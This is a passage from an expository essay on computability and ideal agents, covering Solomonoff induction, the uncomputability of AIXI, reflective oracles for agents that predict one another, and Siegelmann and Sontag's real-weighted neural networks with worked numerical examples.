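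In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) found that a little extra information removes this obstacle. If each example comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps its computation took, correct up to some unknown constant factor, the learner can list all pairs of a program and a factor. It proposes the program from the first pair that gives the right value for every example so far within the factor times the stated number of steps. Wrong pairs eventually fail, and the first right one stays, much as in the queue of witnesses. Without the upper limits, a wrong program might run forever on some example, and the learner could never be sure that it had failed. The learner can also succeed from examples alone if it knows that the function belongs to a limited class, such as the functions computable in polynomial time.

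Papazov and Flammarion argue that learning from examples alone is an unrealistic test. Teachers show their pupils the steps, and language models reason better after training on worked solutions. Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can simulate whatever the brain does.

Their positive results don't show how many examples a learner will need. They also studied a learner that sees every outward step, like a student watching a teacher write on a blackboard. Even for functions computable in linear time, no general method can supply a set of examples that is guaranteed to be enough and is also either feasible in size or computable by a program.

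### Solomonoff induction

Gold's learner has to settle on one program. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from 1964, keeps every program that fits the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It assigns to a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which x ⊑ U(p).

Here U is a fixed universal machine, U(p) is what it prints when it runs p, and x ⊑ U(p) means that this output begins with x. The length of p in bits is |p|, so 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each bit. M(x) is therefore the probability that U prints something beginning with x if its program is random. The probability that the next symbol after x will be a is M(xa) / M(x).

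As a toy example, suppose only two programs print strings that begin with 0101. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 0, that rules out the 13-bit program.

Solomonoff's method learns quickly, as measured by the number of errors it makes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result for data from any source whose probabilities a program can compute. If a predictor that already knew these probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows no faster than the square root of E.

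But M is not computable. A program can approximate it from below by running all programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−|p|) once the output of p begins with x. The total never falls, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet produced x will still add to it. The prediction M(xa) / M(x) is a ratio of two such totals, so its approximation can move up or down, but it converges in the limit. A trial-and-error machine can therefore compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

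### How AIXI chooses

AIXI combines this kind of prediction with planning. At each time t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a mixture of all the candidates:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν.

It then takes the action aₜ that maximises

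Σ max Σ … max Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | past, aₜ…aₘ).

The sums run over the possible percepts eₜ through eₘ, and the maxima between them run over the agent's later actions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ν | A candidate environment, which gives a probability for the percepts that follow any actions |
| w(ν) | Its weight before any evidence, which is never zero and depends on the universal machine U |
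| ξ | The weighted mixture of all the candidates |
| γₜ | How much a reward at time t counts |
| m | The last time step that the agent takes into account |

For an agent with an unlimited future, m grows without limit. The weights γₜ then have to add up to a finite number.

A small example shows how the formula's alternating sums and maxima can favor exploration. An agent has two turns and two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in one environment, which has weight 0.4, and always gives 0 in the other, which has weight 0.6. Pulling left twice gives a total of 1. If the agent pulls right first, it learns which environment it is in and can then choose the better lever. With probability 0.4 it gets 1 + 1, and with probability 0.6 it gets 0 + 0.5, so the expected total is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The agent should therefore start with the right lever, even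 though the left one gives more on average on the first turn. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore, but exploring is the best plan when there is enough time to use what it reveals.

AIXI does the same with every environment that a program could simulate.

### Why no program is AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable by an argument that resembles the one about D and the halting tester:

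1. Suppose that some program P always takes AIXI's actions.
2. Build an environment μ that runs P to find out what AIXI would do next. As long as the agent does exactly that, it gets a reward of 0. After its first different action, it gets 1 for ever.
3. Since P is a program, μ is computable. It is therefore one of AIXI's candidates and has some weight w(μ) above zero.
4. Put AIXI in μ. It follows P, because P takes its actions, so it gets nothing. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects shrinks towards 0 and eventually falls below w(μ).
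5. But μ has fitted all the evidence perfectly, so its share of the mixture is still at least w(μ). A different action would get the full reward in μ, so its expected reward is at least w(μ).
6. AIXI would therefore take the different action, contrary to what P does. So there is no such program.

AIXI escapes the trap only because no program can predict it. For the same reason, the environments it considers do not generally include a world with a second AIXI, so it is badly suited to dealing with agents like itself.

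The trap in step 2 works against any agent that a program can imitate, because for each such agent there is an environment that rewards only actions the agent doesn't take. If the lookup-table argument is right, the trap also works against people, yet nobody regards this as a defect in human intelligence.

### How far from computable

Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to AIXI being one of them.

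One difficulty is that two actions may be exactly equally good, but the machine still has to settle on one. Suppose the true value of both is 0.7. The machine's estimates might be 0.701 and 0.699, then 0.6998 and 0.7001, and so on. If it always picks the action with the higher estimate, it may switch for ever. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small error ε of the best. The machine can then keep its current choice unless another looks better by a clear margin, and since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching. Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses little value by accepting a slightly worse action.

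The other obstacle is that AIXI's mixture contains environments that stop producing percepts at some point, because no program can filter them all out. One can think of these worlds as ending. Hutter's original definition of value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, adds up the rewards to time m, multiplies by the probability that the world lasts until m, and lets m grow. It therefore counts only the rewards in worlds that last forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then the world continues forever with no further reward. The iterative agent values the first action at zero and chooses the second, so it doesn't maximise expected reward. Iterative value is also hard to approximate, because one can't tell whether a world that has lasted so far will last forever.

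Leike and Hutter replace this with a recursive definition. If h is the history so far and aₜ the next action,

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ (γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · W(h aₜ eₜ)) · ν(eₜ | h aₜ), summed over the percepts eₜ,

where Γₜ is the sum of all the weights γ from time t onwards. Each reward now counts when it arrives, whatever happens to the world later. Since no reward is negative, looking further ahead can only raise the total. A program can approximate it from below, as with M.

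The table shows how many nested limits are enough for each version. One limit makes a version limit computable, and none makes it computable.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI without end, iterative value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI without end, recursive value | 2 | 1 |

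The first row assumes that the environment and the weights γ are computable. An agent that already knows such an environment can plan almost perfectly with an ordinary program, so most of AIXI's uncomputability comes from having to learn which of all the computable worlds it is in.

These numbers are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also prove that some of them cannot be lowered, but these results are narrower than "AIXI is not limit computable" suggests. For the iterative AIXI without end, they construct one universal machine for which even the version within ε is not limit computable. For an arbitrary universal machine, they prove only that AIXI is not computable. They also prove that ties can make the exact best action impossible to find in the limit, but this proof concerns agents that know a specially designed environment, not AIXI itself.

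### Does a perfect agent have to be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter wanted to reduce the number of limits needed to compute AIXI to one because they hold that any ideal of a perfect agent needs to be limit computable. If it isn't, no ordinary machine can approach it, and they think it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A limit computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer and gets arbitrarily close to the right one if it runs long enough.

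The requirement is attractive, but meeting it guarantees little in practice because "long enough" has no computable bound. A crude approximation to Solomonoff's method might run every program of up to 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text. Even that is infeasible, because there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ such programs.

An ideal can be useful even if it is not limit computable. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation to AIXI, which Leike and Hutter count among the impressive applications inspired by the theory. The recursive definition was still four years away, and the standard infinite-horizon AIXI was the version that can fail to be limit computable. The researchers kept the formula's overall plan of weighing simple models by the evidence and searching ahead for reward, and replaced the parts that no machine could carry out.

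### What an uncomputable ideal implies for AGI

Every agent on an ordinary computer falls short of AIXI, the best possible agent, because AIXI is uncomputable. But people fall short of it too, since they don't consider every computable world and don't find the best plan in the worlds they do consider. AGI only has to match people, so AIXI's uncomputability doesn't show that general intelligence needs more than a Turing machine.

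Leike and Hutter also point out that for any fixed lifetime the best policy is finite, so some program follows it exactly. Only the function that maps any lifetime length to its best policy is uncomputable. This is the lookup-table argument again, and it has the same weakness, since nobody may be able to find the table. AGI on a computer could therefore at most approximate AIXI, and the theory doesn't establish how closely.

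Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, uses the hierarchy to argue that human-level intelligence has an upper bound at Σ₂, a class that contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function. He concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not lead to superintelligence, because it would not help with those problems. But people may fall far short of this bound, and a machine could surpass them without solving the hardest problems in Σ₂.

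It is also doubtful that AIXI is the right ideal. The weights w(ν) depend on the universal machine U, and the theory does not determine which machine is correct. Suppose that U gives a very large weight to a world in which any action except doing nothing leads to zero reward for ever. As long as doing nothing brings some reward, AIXI may never test this belief and discover that it is wrong. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that unlucky or malicious choices of U can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that they undermine all the existing senses in which AIXI is optimal. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only by a measure that uses the same universal machine, and concludes that any claim that a piece of software is intelligent depends on what interprets the software.

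Leike does offer a replacement with a guarantee that doesn't depend on a lucky choice. This agent is limit computable, and in the long run it does about as well, on average over time, as the best policy for whatever environment it is in. To do so, it has to keep exploring, which can be fatal in a world with traps.

Both agents still assume unlimited time and memory for each decision. Wang objects that this changes what counts as rational. *A General Theory of Intelligence* holds that different assumptions about knowledge and resources lead to different standards of doing the right thing. A driver who sees a child run into the road has about a second to act. Braking on a rough guess is better than starting a calculation that would eventually find the ideal response, and a theory of the ideal response doesn't specify which rough guesses the driver should rely on.

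## Reflective oracles for agents that predict one another

No program can simulate AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, so AIXI's hypotheses generally exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. The second agent has the same gap, and the theory does not guarantee that the two will learn to predict each other. That is a serious omission in an account of ideal intelligence, since people use much of their intelligence to deal with other people.

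A stronger machine doesn't solve the problem. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty before anyone had defined AIXI. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them after every round and always takes the best action according to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof requires every player to give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually follow. This probability can be tiny, because a true hypothesis keeps predicting well while false ones lose weight.

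This condition is easy to meet in small examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes players who consider only strategies of one kind: cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the different values of t, the best reply is another strategy of this kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

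Adding the missing strategy can leave another one missing, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose Ann adds Bob's strategy to the list she considers. Her beliefs change, and her best reply may change with them. Bob's list may not include her new reply, and if he adds it, his best reply may change too. Ann and Bob need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that same list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that it took 22 years to find a rich one.

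### What a reflective oracle answers

The solution relies on a kind of oracle that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. The oracle answers questions about machines that can query it, and some of its answers are random.

A query has three parts: a machine T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. T may toss coins and query the oracle. Roughly, the question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. Let P₁ be the probability that T outputs 1 and P₀ the probability that it outputs 0. They may add up to less than 1, because T may run for ever. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle follows three rules:

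- If P₁ > p, it answers 1.
- If P₀ > 1 − p, it answers 0.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

For example, suppose that T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs for ever with probability 0.3.

| p in the query | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Always 1 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 1, 0 or random |
| Above 0.8 | Always 0 |

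Wyeth and colleagues are stricter about the middle row. Their oracle has a single crossover point between 0.5 and 0.8. It answers 1 below that point and 0 above it, and may randomise only at the point itself. In effect, it divides the 0.3 chance of running for ever between the outputs 0 and 1. Another machine can locate the crossover by repeatedly halving the interval. This gives it probabilities for T's two outputs that sum to 1, without running T, which might never stop.

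### A machine that does the opposite

The proof that no program solves the halting problem uses a program that does the opposite of what a tester predicts. The same trick fails against a reflective oracle. Let L be a machine that queries the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A standard programming technique gives L access to its own text.)

The oracle cannot always give the same answer about L. If it always answered 1, L would always output 0, and the rules would require the answer 0. If it always answered 0, L would always output 1, and the rules would require the answer 1.

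Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time, and the rules require a = 1, a contradiction. If a is more than 1/2, L outputs 0 more than half the time, and the rules require a = 0, also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. L then outputs each digit half the time, neither of the first two rules applies, and the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin. If L's query used p = 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.2, and L would output 1 with probability 0.8.

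L cannot predict the coin toss, because every query gets a fresh random answer. The contradiction would return if a program could calculate the oracle's probabilities to within 1/3. L could run that program instead of querying the oracle, find the likelier answer about itself, and output the opposite. This involves no randomness, so L's output would be certain and the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty. But L would output the opposite of that answer. Therefore, no program can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities.

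### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to follow the rules for every machine at once, including machines whose behaviour depends on its answers about other machines. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this is possible. Their proof considers two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. The tables can start with any values, and an update works as follows:

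1. For each query, compare p with the machine's probability in the second table. The new answer is 1 if the machine's probability is higher than p, 0 if it is lower, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If the machine stops, its new probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it tosses a coin or queries the oracle, its new probability is the average for the two situations that could follow, weighted by how likely each one is. (A machine in the middle of a calculation counts as a machine in its own right.)

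A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if an update can leave the pair unchanged. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that at least one such pair exists.

The machine L shows why the theorem needs an oracle that can randomise. On a graph of the answer the rules require against the actual probability a, the required answer is 1 when a is less than 1/2 and 0 when a is more than 1/2. The oracle is consistent where the required answer equals a, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. The rules permit any answer when a is exactly 1/2, so a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph, and the diagonal has to cross it. Without that line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and could miss the diagonal.

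### Finding one by trial and error

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues supplied one, a program whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit computable. Their program puts all possible queries in a list and works in stages:

1. At stage k, choose provisional probabilities for the answers to the first k queries, in steps of 2⁻ᵏ and close to the values from the previous stage.
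2. Run the machines in those queries for k steps, using the provisional answers, and check whether any answer already breaks the rules.
3. If none does, go on to the next stage. If every available choice fails, go back and change an earlier one.

Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of choices never fails. Each stage offers only finitely many choices, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely many times.

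Leike and colleagues use this result to prove that no single method solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a method would work with the limit computable oracle. Solving the halting problem is enough to calculate the values to which a program's guesses converge, so a machine could use the method to calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction because its answers about machines that never halt need not mean anything.

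### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. They cannot both predict each other correctly. If Ann chooses heads, Bob will choose tails, but then Ann should have chosen tails. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

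With a reflective oracle, the programs can work like this:

1. Ann has a test program that runs Bob's program and outputs 1 if Bob chooses heads and 0 if he chooses tails.
2. Ann's program queries whether the test program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It chooses heads if the answer is 1 and tails if the answer is 0.
3. Bob's program does the same with a test program that outputs 1 if Ann chooses tails and 0 if she chooses heads.

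Each player's program makes a single query and stops, so there is no endless loop. Suppose Bob chose heads more than half the time. The oracle would have to answer 1 to Ann, who would always choose heads. Bob's test program would then always output 0, so he would always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming he chose tails more than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. Bob must therefore choose heads exactly half the time, and so must Ann. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program contains an instruction to randomise, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

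The method works for any choice between two actions whose expected values, u₀ and u₁, lie between 0 and 1. The test program outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove the converse, that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it.

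Standard game theory represents the players separately from the rest of the world. Here Ann's program treats Bob as another process in its environment, and the equilibrium follows from each player choosing the best action.

### Learning to predict an equal

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob know each other's programs, but agents like AIXI have to learn what they face. Leike and colleagues extended the method to such agents. Their agents consider every environment that a machine with the reflective oracle can simulate. A machine with the oracle can also produce the combined prediction from all these environments and the best strategy given that prediction. The hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other agents of this kind, so every agent has its grain of truth.

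The oracle removes both obstacles that Leike and Hutter found in computing AIXI. When an environment stops producing percepts, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. When two actions are equally good, the agent doesn't have to detect the tie, because either answer from the oracle leads to a best action.

Wyeth and colleagues use the same construction to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, which they say the 2016 paper did not fully satisfy. In a known game that repeats forever, agents that start with beliefs about all the strategies in the class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, agents that care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

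This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. For instance, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which a small random number is added to each payoff. Heads and tails then almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player has one best choice and doesn't randomise. An opponent who had learned to predict that choice would exploit it. So the players either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class of games is countable and excludes games whose payoffs are changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the values of heads and tails exactly equal through its answers about machines that never stop.

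If the agents don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and either could do better by changing its play. But each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tests that belief and they never reach an equilibrium.

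Thompson sampling solves this problem. From time to time, the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. This makes it explore enough to correct beliefs like those in the example. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 1 over time. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't initially know there are other players. The strategies can also be limit computable.

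An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Leike points out that two such agents may not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world, as if it were playing a video game. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world and obeys its laws. The most direct way to build this into the theory is to apply Solomonoff's method of prediction to the agent's actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

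Joint AIXI's own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses, and this can stop it from learning even a trivial world. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. They show that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's usual predictor, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number. However, the proof uses an adversary to pick the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. A standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 removes the failure in deterministic worlds.

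With a reflective oracle, AIXI can learn to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, mainly because some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent by trial and error. The oracle also helps Self-AIXI, an earlier design that predicts its own future behaviour and improves only its next action, whereas AIXI plans everything in advance. The theory of Self-AIXI had assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies for which this is true. But Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never find the best strategy, because it too can hold a belief that it never tests.

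Meulemans and colleagues go further and let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about other agents. Suppose two identical copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own will defect. An agent that expects its copy to decide as it does will cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and the reflective oracle doesn't settle this because it can support both kinds of agent.

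Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle for these agents, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single universal prediction, which combines the predictions of all machines that can query this oracle.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any machine | The next digit, according to the universal prediction |
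| Initial beliefs | May differ between agents | The same for all agents |
| Number of queries | Unlimited | Each machine must fix a limit before each output |
| Calculations that never stop | May count as a 0 or a 1 | Add nothing to the prediction |
| Planning | Can cover an endless future | Covers a finite number of steps, which may grow over time |

The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff's original method, in which a program that produces no more output adds nothing to the prediction. But the requirement that all agents begin with the same beliefs is a serious drawback in a theory of how different agents come to understand one another.

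### One oracle for everyone

Both approaches assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. It matters because there are many reflective oracles. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right, and each of these equilibria has its own reflective oracle. If one driver's oracle leads to the first equilibrium and the other's leads to the second, they crash, even though each oracle is consistent by itself. The theory therefore explains how agents reach an equilibrium partly by assuming that something has already coordinated them.

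The agents could agree to run the same search for a limit computable oracle, but that would also be coordination. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share an oracle. The assumption of a shared oracle is easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself and its surroundings, because it can use one oracle for both.

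Some reflective oracles are not limit computable. The rules barely constrain an oracle's answers about machines that never stop, so those answers can encode any information, even the solution to the halting problem. A theorem about what agents can do with "a reflective oracle" therefore doesn't show that a program could approximate those agents, unless the theorem holds for a limit computable oracle.

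Even then, an agent cannot tell when its approximation is good enough to use, because a trial-and-error search does not indicate when an answer is final. In matching pennies, if Ann acted on a provisional answer that made her always choose heads, Bob could win every round. Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle is its unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

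Many practical cases don't need an uncomputable oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of queries about machines that always stop and that make a limited number of queries, all from the same set. They show how to turn these queries into an ordinary game. Any Nash equilibrium of that game gives the oracle's answers, and a program can search for an equilibrium. The two queries in matching pennies become a game with six players. Agents need an uncomputable oracle when they consider every possible machine, including those that may never stop. People don't do that when they predict one another, and their limited time and memory end any chain of "she thinks that I think".

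## Neural networks with real-valued weights

A machine with an oracle or with advice gets its extra power from an uncomputable source of information outside itself. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag described a neural network that holds this information internally, in the digits of the strength of one connection. If that strength is a suitable uncomputable number, the network can solve problems that no Turing machine can, even with a fixed number of neurons. The idea is appealing because voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain's nerve cells also seem to vary continuously.

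### The network

The network that Siegelmann and Sontag describe in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* has N neurons and M input lines. Each neuron holds a number between 0 and 1, and all the neurons change at once by the rule

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

The first sum runs over the neurons and the second over the input lines.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ(t) | The number that neuron i holds at time t |
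| uⱼ(t) | The signal on input line j, either 0 or 1 |
| aᵢⱼ | The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i |
| bᵢⱼ | The weight of the connection from input line j to neuron i |
| cᵢ | A constant that neuron i adds at every step |
| σ | A function that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves other numbers alone |

For example, suppose a neuron has connections from two others. The first holds 0.6 and its connection has weight 0.5. The second holds 0.1 and its connection has weight 2. If the receiving neuron's constant is −0.2, its next value is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second neuron held 0.8, the sum would be 1.7 and the next value would be 1.

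The network receives a question as a string of bits, one per step, and outputs a single 0 or 1 as the answer. Only the values inside the network are continuous. It uses the same neurons and weights for questions of any length.

*The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (Costa and Leong, 2013) describes how the kind of numbers used as weights determines what the network can compute.

| Weights | With unlimited time | In polynomial time |
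|---|---|---|
| Integers | What finite automata can decide | The same |
| Rational numbers | What Turing machines can decide | P |
| Real numbers | Every yes-or-no problem | P/poly |

With integer weights, every neuron holds 0 or 1, so a network of N neurons has at most 2ᴺ states. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. With rational weights, a neuron can hold a fraction with as many digits as necessary, and those digits can store the contents of a whole tape. According to *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003), 886 neurons are enough to compute everything that Turing machines can.

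P/poly is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with advice that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. One real weight is enough to reach this class, but not every irrational number works. A program can calculate as many digits of π or √2 as a simulation needs, so a network with one of those weights computes nothing that a Turing machine can't.

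### Reading answers from one number

Suppose that the answers to the first four questions on a list are yes, no, yes and yes. Write 3 for yes and 1 for no, and use these as the digits of a number in base 4:

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 3/256 = 223/256.

If a neuron holds q, the network can read the first answer and then remove it with two formulas that Cabessa and Strozecki (2025) use in *Refined Kolmogorov complexity of analog, evolving and stochastic recurrent neural networks*:

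answer = σ(4q − 2)
rest = σ(4q − 2 × answer − 1)

The rest becomes the new q.

| Question | q | 4q − 2 | Answer | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223/256 | 1.484 | 1 (yes) | 31/64 |
| 2 | 31/64 | −0.0625 | 0 (no) | 15/16 |
| 3 | 15/16 | 1.75 | 1 (yes) | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 (yes) | 0 |

Neurons can calculate both formulas. Because the encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3, q is at most 1/2 if the next answer is no and at least 3/4 if it is yes. This gap means the network never has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers.

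A weight with infinitely many digits can store the answers to any problem, one for every possible string of bits. A network with that weight can solve the problem, but it has to read through the list to find the right answer. The last 20-bit string is number 2,097,150 on the list, and each additional bit roughly doubles the search time. Networks with real weights can therefore decide every problem only if they are allowed exponential time.

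To answer in polynomial time, the network needs a shorter table. One version of the halting problem has only one question of each length, because a string of n 1s stands for the question of whether the nth program on a list halts. The network then has to read only n digits. For other problems in P/poly, Siegelmann and Sontag store a circuit for each input length. They write the circuits one after another in base 9, with an 8 in front of each. For instance, the digits 022242 describe a NOT gate connected only to the second of three inputs. The network counts 8s until it reaches the circuit for the length of its question, then copies that circuit and simulates it. About 1,000 neurons are enough for every problem in the class, and only one weight has to change from problem to problem.

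The network still has limits. Siegelmann and Sontag show that most problems need exponential time even with real weights, and they think it unlikely that the networks can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Costa and Leong treat the weight as an oracle that the machine reads digit by digit. They prove that if P = NP, the corresponding classes for these networks are also equal, whatever the weight is. This is not true of oracles in general, so the weight is a fairly restricted oracle.

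### How many digits a run uses

Each reading step multiplies q, and any error in q, by 4. To read the 100th answer correctly, the network needs a weight accurate to about one part in 4¹⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the number of digits that can affect the output is at most proportional to the number of steps, because an error in any such network can grow by no more than a fixed factor at each step. For a network with seven neurons, two input lines and no weight larger than 4, their bound on that factor is 50, so fewer than 600 binary digits are enough for 100 steps.

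This result also explains why the networks can solve only problems in P/poly in polynomial time. A Turing machine that receives the relevant digits as advice can simulate the network step by step. Cabessa and Strozecki estimate that simulating t steps of the network takes at most about t³ steps. For any run of a fixed length, some rational number could replace the real weight without changing the output.

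### Weights that change

A brain's synaptic weights change as it learns. In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) studied networks whose weights may change at every step. They found that rational weights are then enough to solve the problems in P/poly, even if the changing weights only switch between two values, such as 0 and 1. Real weights or more complicated changes add no computational power.

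A weight that switches between 0 and 1 delivers one binary digit per step, so over time it can supply the digits that a fixed real weight would contain. As Cabessa and Siegelmann point out, the network gains power only if no program could generate the pattern of switching. Upgrades to an interactive machine add power only under the same condition.

They think such patterns are likely in nature because the environment does not follow a program written in advance and because quantum physics involves pure chance. But a process can be computable even if nobody programmed it, and random changes, like coin tosses, would not help answer halting questions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning gives brains extra power. In an artificial network, a program usually makes the changes, in which case the pattern is computable from the training data and any random numbers the program uses.

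There are also many levels between P and P/poly. In 1997, Siegelmann, José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà found that a network's level depends on how far one can compress the digits of its weight. Suppose every digit is 0 except those in positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which store uncomputable answers. The first million digits then contain only 19 answers, so a network that reads all million gets very little advice. Cabessa and Strozecki obtain this hierarchy by a more general method and extend it to networks with changing weights and networks that toss coins. The hierarchy shows that the power comes from the information in the weight, and that infinitely many digits are not enough.

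### Davis's objection

Costa and Leong quote the logician Martin Davis's objection that the uncomputability Siegelmann gets from her networks is "nothing more than the non-computability she has built into them".

In the example with four answers, the network answers correctly because someone worked out the answers and wrote them into q. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a page about Siegelmann's research, presents the model as able to solve the halting problem. It can, but only if its weight already contains the solution, and an engineer would have to know the answers to set that weight.

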